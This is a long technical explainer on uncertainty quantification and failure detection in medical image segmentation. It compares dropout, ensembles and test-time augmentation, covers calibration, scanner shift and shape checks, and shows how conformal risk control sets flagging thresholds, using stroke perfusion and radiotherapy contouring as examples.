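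**Test-time augmentation** changes the image instead of the network. The software flips or rotates the scan, segments each altered copy, reverses the change in each mask and compares the masks. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) notes that the masks often differ at boundaries and on thin structures, even where dropout shows only moderate uncertainty. The altered images must be anatomically plausible. A flipped photograph of a mole still looks normal, but flipping an abdominal scan left to right puts the liver on the wrong side.

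| Estimator | What changes between passes | Networks to train | Passes per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | 1 | Usually 10 to 50 |
| Ensemble | The network | Often 3 to 5 | Often 3 to 5 |
| Test-time augmentation | The image | 1 | One per altered copy |

Running a network repeatedly to estimate its uncertainty can use up much of the available time. In the radiotherapy study where a network took about a minute to produce contours, 20 passes in sequence could take up to 20 minutes, longer than the physician's average review of 12.5 minutes. Running passes in parallel on several processors would shorten this. Live ultrasound allows 40 milliseconds per frame, which would leave 2 milliseconds for each of 20 sequential passes. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* describes faster methods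 that train a network to output its uncertainty in one pass.

Perfusion software that applies the 30% rule doesn't use a neural network, so dropout and retraining don't apply. A vendor could still vary the threshold and report how much the core volume changes. For the 61-year-old woman whose core was 40 ml at one threshold and zero at another, this would have shown that the figure depended heavily on the threshold, though not how likely it was to be wrong.

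### Entropy and mutual information

Dropout, ensembles and augmentation all produce several probabilities for each voxel, p₁ to p_N. Their average is p̄. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the probability is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

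MI = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)] ÷ N

In theory, H(p̄) measures the total uncertainty, the average of the separate entropies measures the aleatoric part, and mutual information measures the epistemic part.

If five models all output 0.5 for a voxel, their average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the five models instead output 0.99, 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, their average is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit. But four of the models have an entropy of only 0.08 bits each, so the average of the five entropies is 0.26 bits and the mutual information is about 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 bits.

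| Outputs of the five models | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

A map of total entropy would show the first two voxels in the same colour. Mutual information distinguishes the voxel on the blurred edge, where every model's prediction is uncertain, from the one where the models' predictions conflict.

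However, disagreement between models is only an indirect measure of what they haven't learned. If all five models trained on the same scans and none of those scans showed a bladder made from bowel, all five could output 0.99 for the wrong label on a scan that did. The mutual information would then be zero, as in the last row.

In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two measures separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They built artificial 3D images of spheres and cubes. To create ambiguity, they blurred the spheres' edges and simulated three raters who drew those edges differently. To create unfamiliar images, they changed the objects' colour, shape or position. On these images, the measures behaved largely as the theory predicts, but on real CT scans of lung nodules, each outlined by four raters, mutual information often picked up the raters' disagreement as well.

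Three earlier papers disagreed about which kind of uncertainty test-time augmentation captures. Two claimed it was aleatoric and the third claimed it was epistemic, but none had direct evidence. Kahl and colleagues tested it and found that it behaved much like an ensemble, which supports the epistemic claim.

In a larger comparison, *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of methods on lung CT, MRI of throat cancer and photographs of the retina. In every combination that modelled epistemic uncertainty separately, epistemic uncertainty averaged less than a fifth of aleatoric uncertainty. Total entropy was therefore nearly the same as aleatoric uncertainty, and a map of total entropy would barely show a gap in training. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding the two didn't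 help. The problem was smaller with ensembles than with dropout, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks performed best overall.

### From voxels to a volume

A neurologist applying a 70 ml limit needs a range for the volume. Adding up the voxel uncertainties doesn't give one, because it ignores whether the voxels tend to be wrong together.

Suppose 1,000 voxels at the edge of a core each have a probability of 0.5. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number that belong to the core is

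SD = 0.5 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

where n is 1,000. If the voxels err independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 16 voxels. If they all err together, ρ is 1 and it is 500. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 159. Neighbouring errors usually are correlated, since software that draws the boundary too far out at one voxel tends to do the same at the next.

At 200 voxels per millilitre, those 1,000 voxels make up 5 ml. If the rest of the core is known to be 65.5 ml, the expected volume is 68 ml. If the voxel errors are independent, the standard deviation is 0.08 ml and the core is almost certainly under the limit. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the volume is equally likely to be 65.5 ml or 70.5 ml, and the larger volume is over the limit. The uncertainty map is identical in both cases. Summing the map's values is also misleading because larger objects have more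 edge voxels. Kahl and colleagues found that the summed uncertainty of a scan with one object followed the object's size.

Sampling whole masks solves this problem. A probabilistic U-Net, for example, draws a few random numbers and feeds them into the segmentation network, so each draw changes the entire mask. One draw may give a generous outline and the next a tight one, as two clinicians might. A stochastic segmentation network instead learns how voxel scores vary together and samples them jointly. The software then measures the volume of each mask. If 6 of 20 sampled masks exceed 70 ml, the estimated chance that the core is over the limit is 30%. The calculation for the invented patient with a 62 ml core used the same standard deviation for everybody, whereas sampled masks would give each patient a separate spread of volumes.

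A volume range computed from sampled segmentations still needs testing, because the samples can all share the same mistake. A developer can check whether the 90% ranges contain the reference volume in about 90% of new patients. Kahl and colleagues found that stochastic segmentation networks were best at reproducing disagreement between raters but poor at identifying failed segmentations.

### Calibration and error ranking

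Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among voxels labelled as tumour with a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be tumour. The usual score, expected calibration error, sorts voxels into groups by probability and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |c_b − a_b|

where group b contains n_b of the n voxels, c_b is their average stated probability and a_b is the share that were correct.

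Error ranking is the ability to give wrong voxels higher uncertainty than correct ones. Its usual score, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong voxel has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A network can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish its errors from its correct labels, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two networks each mislabel 20% of voxels. The first assigns a probability of 0.8 to every label. It is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help a reviewer find the errors, so its AUROC is 0.5. The second assigns 0.99 to every correct label and 0.98 to every wrong one. A reviewer who starts with the least certain voxels would see all the errors before any correct labels, so its AUROC is 1. But its average probability is 0.988 while its accuracy is 0.8,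 a calibration error of 0.19.

Ranking regions by uncertainty is enough to direct a reviewer to the worst parts of a mask. Calibration matters when someone acts on the probability itself, for example by accepting any contour with less than a 1% chance of a serious error. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) cites warnings from several evaluations that good calibration doesn't imply good error detection.

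Calibration is often easy to improve on familiar scans. In temperature scaling, a developer divides every score z by a constant chosen on separate validation scans. With a constant of 2, a score of 4 becomes 2 and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Scores keep their sign, so the mask doesn't change. For a single network that separates one structure from the background, the ranking of pixels by uncertainty doesn't change either. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) found that temperature scaling cut calibration error substantially and added almost no computation to training.

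An uncertainty estimate can also have a high AUROC despite a serious weakness. Wong and colleagues compared two networks on 126 brain tumour patients, and both scored about 0.98. The scores may be this high partly because most voxels in a brain scan are far from the tumour and easy to label, so almost any error looks uncertain by comparison. Shet and colleagues scored only voxels in and around the tumour and got about 0.87.

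One of the two networks showed almost no uncertainty for enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast dye. Its uncertainty was as low for patients whose mask of this part was badly wrong as for patients whose mask was good. The paper gives a calibration error of 0.915 for this network, which is hard to reconcile with its Dice coefficient of 0.714. The choice of voxels may have inflated the calibration error, because voxels with a probability below 0.1 were counted only if they were tumour. The low uncertainty on bad masks is a concern whatever the exact calibration error.

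### Comparing estimators by the errors a reviewer would catch

In *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Maganti and Gowda (2026) tested the estimators in a way closer to clinical use. They ranked the pixels of each image by uncertainty, sent the most uncertain 20% to a hypothetical reviewer, and measured the share of all errors the reviewer would see. Holding back part of an output for human review is called deferral.

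The study used four public datasets. DRIVE and FIVES contain photographs of the retina, and the task is to outline the blood vessels. ISIC 2018 contains photographs of skin lesions, and Kvasir-SEG contains images of bowel polyps.

| Dataset | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| FIVES | 520 | 120 | 160 |
| ISIC 2018 | 1,686 | 389 | 519 |
| Kvasir-SEG | 650 | 150 | 200 |

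The researchers compared the estimators by AUROC before considering the reviewer. They measured uncertainty by the variance of the probabilities across passes and by the mutual information.

| Dataset | Measure | Dropout, 6 passes | Dropout, 50 passes | Augmentation, 6 passes | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | Variance | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.806 |
| DRIVE | Mutual information | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.799 |
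| FIVES | Variance | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| FIVES | Mutual information | 0.859 | 0.882 | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| ISIC 2018 | Variance | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| ISIC 2018 | Mutual information | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| Kvasir-SEG | Variance | 0.832 | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.908 |
| Kvasir-SEG | Mutual information | 0.864 | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.907 |

No estimator was best on every dataset. Augmentation beat dropout in all 24 comparisons where both used the same number of passes (two, four or six). With 50 passes against augmentation's six, dropout matched augmentation on DRIVE and beat it on FIVES. The ensemble beat augmentation on FIVES and ISIC 2018 but did worse on DRIVE, and the difference on Kvasir-SEG was not significant.

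The ordinary output probability did well for a measure that requires no extra computation. Augmentation had the higher AUROC in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network, by a small margin on average, and the output probability had the higher AUROC in the other two.

Whether augmentation or the output probability did better also depended on the score used. In four of the nine combinations, one method had the better AUROC but the other caught more errors when the reviewer saw 20% of the pixels. This can happen because the AUROC depends on where every error falls in the ranking, while the reviewer sees only the top fifth. Suppose one method puts 70% of the errors in the top fifth and the rest in the bottom fifth, and another puts 60% in the top fifth and the rest in the fifth below it. If errors are rare, the first method has an AUROC of about 0.66 and the second about 0.82, even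 though the reviewer catches more errors with the first.

Calibration was a poorer guide than AUROC. Across the nine combinations, better calibration didn't reliably go with better error ranking.

On DRIVE, reviewing blocks or connected regions instead of single pixels also changed which estimator performed best in 63% of the settings tested. Changing which errors counted, for example by counting only missed vessels, changed the best estimator in 57%. Clinicians correct contours by region or slice, so a ranking of estimators based on single pixels may not apply to their work.

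Maganti and Gowda also trained a small additional model to predict errors from the uncertainty and other features of the image. For one network on Kvasir-SEG, this raised the share of errors caught with dropout from 58% to 87%, but the share caught with augmentation rose only from 92.5% to 93.9%. A predictor trained on one dataset or network usually did worse on another than a predictor trained for the new setting.

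All the methods performed poorly on thin structures. On the thinnest vessels in DRIVE, the AUROC based on variance was 0.51 for dropout and 0.59 for augmentation, hardly better than guessing. If this also holds for tumours, an uncertainty map could miss a finger-like projection, and part of the tumour could be underdosed as a result.

Some of the difficulty near vessel edges comes from the reference outlines. Two people independently outlined the vessels in the DRIVE images and disagreed on 5.3% of pixels, nearly all within two pixels of a vessel's edge. The uncertainty estimators predicted fairly well where the two would disagree, with an AUROC of about 0.81. On the disputed pixels, however, none did better than chance at predicting whether the network matched the reference.

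The study is a limited guide to decisions in stroke and radiotherapy. It uses flat photographs, not CT or MRI scans, and assumes a hypothetical reviewer who corrects every error on sight. A fifth of the image is also a lot for a physician to check with only a few minutes for all the contours.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar scans

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was developed on and those it is now used on, caused for example by a new scanner or a different group of patients. Uncertainty estimates matter most during a shift, but they can fail in the same way as the mask. The output probability only compares the labels the network has learned, and none of them means "unlike anything in training". If the bladder made from bowel has the texture of ordinary bowel, the score for bowel can be very high. Korreman and Ren warn that calibration tends to worsen outside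 the training distribution and that dropout can miss subtle shifts.

Shet and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates on degraded images by adding noise, blur and uneven brightness to the MRI scans of 271 brain tumour cases. Under severe uneven brightness, a single network's average Dice coefficient fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its calibration error rose by about 25%, but its uncertainty estimate rose by only about 5%. Disagreement between the ensemble's three networks rose by 23% under the same conditions, and by 31% under severe blur.

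The ensemble's advantage is smaller than it looks from these percentages, because the researchers measured disagreement as a variance, which is a squared quantity. A 23% rise in variance is an 11% rise in standard deviation, about double the single network's response. The corruption was also mild, since the Dice coefficient fell by only 0.018.

The same researchers entered an ensemble of five networks in a public challenge with cases from unfamiliar patient groups. The ensemble's Dice coefficients were 0.05 to 0.095 lower than in their own tests, though the two sets of tests used somewhat different settings. It typically failed by missing small, separate tumours. This error is particularly hard to catch with an uncertainty map, because nothing on the map stands out if the network confidently labels the whole lesion as normal brain. The researchers couldn't tell from the challenge's results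 whether uncertainty was high where the ensemble missed tumours.

Other tests on clinical scans are more encouraging. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* used dropout to estimate uncertainty on an external set of MRI scans. The model mislabeled 2.1% of pixels in the least uncertain third, 8.7% in the middle third and 18.4% in the most uncertain third. If the thirds were equal in size, about 7% of all errors were in the least uncertain third, where a reviewer guided by the uncertainty map would probably miss them.

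*Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* reports that mutual information from dropout, averaged over each scan, perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar MRI scans of prostate cancer patients. Perfect separation is easier when the unfamiliar scans look very different from the training scans, so this result doesn't show that dropout would detect a small change in scanner settings. Christensen and colleagues studied a real change of equipment by training on retinal photographs from one camera and testing on photographs from two others. Ensembles were best at identifying the unfamiliar images.

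It is less clear whether ensembles also stay well calibrated under dataset shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites studies in which ensembles did better than single models, and another in which an ensemble was not necessarily better calibrated than its members. These studies concern labels for whole images, so they are only indirect evidence about contours.

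Recalibrating a model in advance may not keep its probabilities reliable when the images change. Maganti and Gowda adjusted a network's probabilities using clean retinal photographs, then tested it on corrupted ones, where the adjustment reduced calibration error in only 3.6% of conditions. This is a weak test of recalibration in general because the dataset, DRIVE, has four validation images. Still, it suggests that a hospital with a new scanner should check the probabilities on its own scans before relying on them.

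## Detecting that a whole output is unreliable

An uncertainty map shows which voxels are doubtful, but a clinician with minutes to act first needs to know whether to use the mask at all. A flag is a warning that the output for this patient may be unreliable. It doesn't determine who must act, so a neurologist may disagree with the flag and use the volume anyway. Deferral is stricter because nobody uses the output until a human has decided the case.

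Averaging the uncertainty map over all voxels is a poor way to flag a failed mask. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of finding failed masks on five public collections of 3D scans, and average confidence was usually among the worst. The average depends partly on the size of the object, and confidence can be high in almost every voxel even when the mask outlines the wrong thing. On one kidney scan, all the networks in an ensemble outlined masses outside the kidneys and an extra kidney. Because the networks agreed, their output contained no sign of the error.

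### Checks on the scan itself

Some checks work without the segmentation mask. Buoso and colleagues give an example from RAPID, in an 85-year-old woman with sudden left-sided weakness. RAPID reported a core of 21 ml and an underperfused region of 82 ml, a ratio of 3.9, which meets the DEFUSE 3 limits. It also displayed a yellow warning about the quality of the source data and the timing of the contrast dye. If the dye arrives late or the scan stops early, the end of the dye curve is missing and the volumes may be wrong. The warning doesn't confirm that this happened, so someone has to inspect the curves.

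RAPID also plots how far the head turned and shifted during the scan. Buoso and colleagues show sharp spikes on these graphs for the 79-year-old man whose core came back as 0 ml. He also had 75 ml of tissue with a Tmax above 4 seconds but none above 6 seconds, which they read as a further sign of a technical fault. This pattern isn't specific to technical faults, because the patient with the missed stroke in the cerebellum had a similar one, with 27 ml above 4 seconds and none above 6.

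Checks of scan quality miss errors that the software makes on good images. A 92-year-old woman had a small infarct deep in the brain that was visible on MRI, but RAPID reported zero for both volumes because the infarct was too small to cross its thresholds. Tests for movement or dye timing would not reveal this error. A sharp CT of a patient whose bladder is made from bowel would also pass such tests, even if the software segmented it wrongly.

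### Checks on shape and volume

Software can check almost instantly whether a mask breaks simple anatomical rules, such as that a bladder should be one connected piece of plausible size or that a stroke core can't be larger than the brain. *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026) combines several such checks for dental images. Its basic score gives 40% of the weight to the network's confidence, 40% to the sharpness of the mask's edge and 20% to whether the mask is in one piece, with a separate penalty if the area is anatomically unrealistic. Because confidence and sharpness make up 80% of the basic score, a crisp outline of the wrong structure could still score well.

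A network can also learn what correct masks look like. A variational autoencoder compresses each mask into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on correct masks, it rebuilds ordinary shapes well and strange ones badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the mask is unreliable. Related methods find a plausible mask close to the software's and use it as a substitute for the correct one. *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs* (2025) warns that this matching can fail, producing a substitute that doesn't resemble the patient's anatomy and making the quality estimate unreliable.

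Shape checks catch fragments, leaks into neighbouring tissue and organs cut off at the edge of the scan, but they miss a plausible shape in the wrong place. For example, one stroke package put a core of ordinary volume in the wrong hemisphere.

They also raise false alarms for unusual patients. In the lung study from the ESTRO congress, typically about 60% of the contours that the shape check flagged were not segmentation errors. In stroke, an almost empty mask can be correct. Buoso and colleagues describe an 81-year-old woman with a blocked main artery, an underperfused region of 128 ml and a core of 3 ml, because other vessels were keeping the tissue alive. A rule that flagged tiny cores would catch the man who moved, but it would also flag patients like her, who are among the best candidates for thrombectomy.

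### Detection of unfamiliar images

Another approach compares the new scan with the training scans. The developer records the network's internal features for every training scan and fits a bell curve to them in many dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance of a new scan is

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x holds the new scan's features, μ holds their averages over the training scans, and Σ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, d is simply the number of standard deviations from the average. The software flags the scan if d is too large.

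Zenk and colleagues found that this method ranked first on most datasets at recognising unfamiliar images, but was not among the best at detecting failed masks. After a hospital buys a new scanner, every image is unfamiliar in some way, yet the network may still segment most of them well. Conversely, several masks in the kidney tumour and COVID-19 datasets failed on images from the same source as the training data.

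Zhu (2026) argues in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* that a system that requests review whenever a case looks unusual will interrupt clinicians over easy cases and let through confident errors on familiar but hard ones. The paper reports no experiments, but the benchmark supports its argument.

Segmentation does sometimes fail on unfamiliar scans. In the prostate collection, some patients had an MRI receiver coil in the rectum, which no training image showed, and their masks failed catastrophically. A sudden run of unfamiliar scans is therefore a good reason for a department to retest its software, but unfamiliarity is weaker evidence about whether one patient's mask is wrong.

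### Prediction of the Dice coefficient

A developer can train a second network on scans and masks with known Dice coefficients to estimate the Dice coefficient of a new mask. In the benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, this method often ranked third among the six in the main comparison, but it did worse on the COVID-19 and prostate scans. The prostate collection had only 21 training and 5 validation scans, which is probably too few for the network to learn to recognize failures.

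Reverse classification accuracy estimates the quality of a mask by training a new segmentation model on the patient's own scan, as if the mask were correct, and testing that model on reference scans with known outlines. If the mask was wrong, the model should do badly on all of them. The software must train a model for every patient, which takes more time than a stroke team has.

Predicted Dice ranks masks from different patients more accurately than it ranks revisions of one patient's mask. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026), AI agents that write segmentation programs trained their own Dice estimators and used them to revise their masks. The rank correlation between estimated and true Dice, where 1 means identical order, was 0.66 to 0.88 across different cases but only 0.25 across revisions of the same case. Of 38 masks that had failed at first, the agents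 rescued 11 with the estimator, 10 by reviewing their work without it, and 36 when they could see the true Dice coefficient. If the same holds for human editing, a physician who corrects a contour can't treat a rise in the predicted score as confirmation that the contour has improved.

Even a perfect prediction of the Dice coefficient would have that metric's weaknesses. The segmentation of the large tumour that misses the finger-like projection would still have a high Dice coefficient, so no sensible threshold would flag it.

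### Comparison with a second model

The last method runs another segmentation model on the same scan and flags the case if the two masks differ. Gupta and Singla (2026) tested it in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, using images from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They trained the main model and a second model of a different design on one dataset, then ran both on 1,223 images from four other datasets. They measured agreement as the Dice coefficient between the two masks, and counted a mask as failed if its Dice coefficient against the expert outline was below 0.5.

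The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing failed masks from acceptable ones. The shape check measures how circular the mask is. The second column of scores leaves out 177 images in which the main model marked nothing.

| Method | All 1,223 images | 1,046 images with a polyp marked |
|---|---|---|
| Second model of a different design | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| Shape check | 0.927 | 0.709 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.905 | 0.621 |

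Much of the success in the first column comes from the empty masks. Every image in the benchmark contained a polyp, so an empty mask was always a failure, and a program could flag it without a second model. But in a real colonoscopy, long stretches of video show no polyp, so an empty mask is usually right.

At the threshold the researchers report, the second model caught 89.4% of the 236 failures, or about 211, and 76.2% of its flags were correct, leaving about 66 false alarms. But 177 of the failures were empty masks, which always raise a flag because they count as zero agreement. Excluding these, the model caught about 34 of 59 failures, and only about a third of its flags were correct. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same images they used for scoring, which tends to make results look better than they would on new images.

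The second model must be able to make different mistakes from the main model. When Gupta and Singla used a separately trained second model with the same design as the main one, the AUROC was 0.923 on all images and 0.783 on the 975 where both models marked something. In another 130 images, both models wrongly found nothing. The study scored two empty masks as disagreement, so it counted these errors as detected. A system that scored them as agreement would have missed all 130, but one that used the study's rule would flag every normal frame of a colonoscopy.

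MedSAM, a large general-purpose model for medical images, did worse still at 0.863, although its design differed most from the main model's. It needs a box around the object to start from, and the researchers took that box from the main model's mask, so if the mask was in the wrong place, the box was too.

The masks from an ensemble's networks can be compared with each other in the same way. Zenk and colleagues averaged the Dice coefficient over all pairs of masks, and this was consistently the best method in their benchmark. They compared it with using a single network's average uncertainty to reject the least certain cases. On the kidney tumour and COVID-19 collections, the masks that remained after rejection had a mean Dice coefficient more than 0.1 higher with the pairwise method, averaged over all thresholds. The method did not flag the kidney scan with the extra kidney, because the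 networks made the same mistake.

Stroke teams could compare perfusion packages in the same way. But in Helsinki, OLEA and RAPID classified target mismatch differently in 24% of patients, so flagging every disagreement would interrupt the team for about one patient in four.

### From a score to a threshold

All of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the software flags an output. Early studies mostly reported how much average segmentation quality improved when the worst-scoring cases were set aside. In a preprint on throat cancer, *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning*, Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 224 patients and tested them on 67 from another hospital. Referring about 22% of patients to an expert raised the Dice coefficient of the rest by about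 5%.

That gain doesn't measure how many bad contours remained among the other 78%. The test was also easier than clinical use, because Sahlsten and colleagues cropped each scan to a 144 mm cube centred on the expert's tumour outline. The networks didn't have to find the tumour in the whole scan, so they had less chance to outline something far from it.

Conformal risk control sets the threshold from a stated limit on errors instead. The hospital needs calibration cases, which are scans with both a software mask and a trusted reference, and a definition of a bad mask. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the most permissive threshold λ that satisfies

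(n ÷ (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases, R(λ) is their average loss at that threshold, B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit.

Suppose the loss is 1 if the software accepts a bad mask without a flag, and 0 otherwise. Then B is 1. If k calibration cases are both accepted and bad, R(λ) is k ÷ n and the condition becomes

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, (k + 1) ÷ 100 must not exceed 0.05, so k can be at most 4. The extra 1 counts the next patient as if the software had accepted a bad mask for them too. Including that patient, at most 5 of the 100 patients have a bad mask that the software accepted. If the next patient is equally likely to be any of the 100, their chance of being one of those 5 is at most 5%.

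A calibration set can be too small to give a usable threshold. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the minimum size as n ≥ B ÷ α − 1, where B is the maximum loss and α is the risk limit. For a 5% limit and B = 1, that is 19 cases. With exactly 19, the threshold cannot let through any bad masks in the calibration set, and with 18 the software would have to flag every patient.

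The limit holds on average over many calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on polyp images. They used a different loss, the share of each polyp that the mask left out, and set the limit at 10%. Over 1,000 random splits into 1,000 calibration and 781 test images, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of the variation between splits comes from the finite number of test images.

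A hospital that wants assurance about its own threshold needs a stricter procedure such as Learn-then-Test, which can keep the chance that the threshold breaks the limit under a chosen level, such as 10%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) found Learn-then-Test more conservative than conformal risk control in its experiments, so using it to set a flag would mean accepting fewer masks.

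### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

The 5% limit applies to all patients, including those the software flags, but a physician looking at an unflagged contour wants to know how often unflagged contours are bad.

The share of all cases in which the software accepts a bad mask can be much lower than the share of accepted masks that are bad. *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications* (Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero, 2026) gives an example in which the software accepts a good mask in 27% of cases, accepts a bad one in up to 5%, and flags the other 68%. At 5%, 5 of every 32 accepted masks are bad, or about 16%. The paper describes the result as less than 5% "of automated segmentations", which could be read as a share of accepted masks, but its formula divides by all cases.

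Conformal risk control can't directly limit the second rate, the share of accepted masks that are bad, because its proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. A stricter threshold can't increase the number of accepted bad masks, but it can increase their share. If the software accepts 20 masks and 2 are bad, the share is 10%. If a stricter threshold then removes 10 good masks and no bad ones, the share rises to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the proof's requirement isn't met, the true average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the user set.

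Learn-then-Test doesn't need the condition, so it can be used for the share among accepted masks. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) instead uses one threshold to select which cases to accept and a second to control errors among them. It applies to classification, where the software can express uncertainty by reporting several possible labels.

Rimez and colleagues, who work on radiotherapy, used the all-patients rate to compare uncertainty estimators on one brain MRI dataset and three CT datasets, covering the pancreas, lung and abdomen. They tested dropout with 20 passes, ensembles of 10 networks, test-time augmentation with 8 altered images, and a method that rebuilds the scan and segments it again. For each method, they set a threshold that accepted bad masks in at most 3% of cases, then counted how many good masks were accepted.

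When a bad mask was defined as one with a Dice coefficient below 0.7, the software could accept good masks in more than half of the brain cases, and in far fewer elsewhere. For the pancreas, most combinations of network and estimator couldn't reliably accept more good masks than the 3% of bad ones they were allowed. Rimez and colleagues call these combinations unsafe. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cut the brain figure to 40% or less. The best estimator changed with the definition of a bad mask and with the error limit, so a hospital can't choose an estimator until it has settled both.

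The study doesn't use the conformal correction, so with 100 calibration cases and a 5% limit, its rule would allow 5 accepted bad masks where conformal risk control allows 4. More importantly, it estimates the share of good masks on the same cases it used to set the threshold, which tends to make the estimate too high.

A Dice cut-off is also a questionable way to define a bad mask in radiotherapy, because the Dice coefficient poorly predicts the dose. Conformal risk control would work just as well if a bad mask were defined as one that leaves part of the tumour underdosed, but someone would have to calculate the dose for every calibration case.

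### A new scanner and a night shift

The 5% limit holds only if the new patient and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A new scanner can break this assumption without any visible sign. If it makes masks worse but hardly changes the uncertainty score, as uneven brightness did in the brain tumour study by Shet and colleagues, more bad masks will pass the old threshold. If it instead makes every image look unfamiliar, the old threshold will keep flagging good masks.

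*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* tested how a change in image source affects error detection on skin photographs. Its software highlights the parts of an image where the mask is probably wrong. Conformal thresholds limit the share of errors left unhighlighted, with separate limits for errors near the mask's edge and errors far from it. With the original thresholds, both shares exceeded their limits on a collection from another source. Recalibrating with 100 images from that collection brought both shares back under their limits on average.

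Similar evidence comes from CT. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each organ and examines how many labelled local scans a hospital needs to restore the guarantee. According to *Region-aware error triage*, which summarises a study of this design, thresholds from one site failed for most organs at another. The number of local scans needed depended on whether the hospital wanted the limit to hold on average or with high probability.

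The scanner and software are the same at night as by day, but patients who arrive at night may be sicker or more restless, and a smaller team may be running the scan. If the hospital calibrated only on daytime scans, the guarantee doesn't cover night patients. If it calibrated on a mixture of day and night scans, the guarantee applies only to the overall error rate. If a fifth of patients come at night, the software could accept bad masks in 15% of night cases and 2.5% of day cases, and the overall rate would still be 5%.

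*Region-aware error triage* found a similar gap between parts of an image. A single threshold for all errors met its overall limit on missed errors, but missed an average of 32% of those far from the mask's edge on skin photographs and 36% on breast ultrasound. Separate thresholds cut these rates to 19% and 21%, but increased the highlighted share of the image by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points.

A hospital could likewise set a separate threshold for night-time patients if it collects enough cases. At two suitable scans a night, collecting 99 cases takes about seven weeks. Each case also needs a trusted reference, such as a follow-up MRI, so the threshold will always lag behind a change in scanner or staffing.

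### False alarms, in products and in research

The yellow warning in RAPID, a commercial product, concerns the source data, not the finished mask. Buoso and colleagues don't give the warning's false-alarm rate, and it can't be estimated from their cases, which they chose for teaching. The sensitivity of 85–92% and specificity of 88–95% they quote for RAPID describe how well its maps identify core and penumbra, not how well the warning identifies bad maps.

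Wu's *Advances in Automated Quality Assurance* reports a test of a research tool on contours that clinicians had drawn for TOPGEAR, a stomach cancer trial. Two networks predicted a band within which the edge of the clinical target volume should lie, and the software flagged contours that strayed too far from it. On 50 test cases, it flagged 91% of the contours that broke the trial's rules and 39% of those that didn't.

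The tool's usefulness depends on how common errors are. If 200 of 1,000 contours are bad, it catches 182 of them and raises 312 false alarms, so 37% of its flags are correct. Reviewers then have to check only about half the contours, which fits the saving Wu suggests for clinical trials. If only 20 of 1,000 are bad, it catches 18 and raises 382 false alarms, so about one flag in 22 is correct. A physician at the treatment console would have to stop for 400 patients to find those 18 errors.

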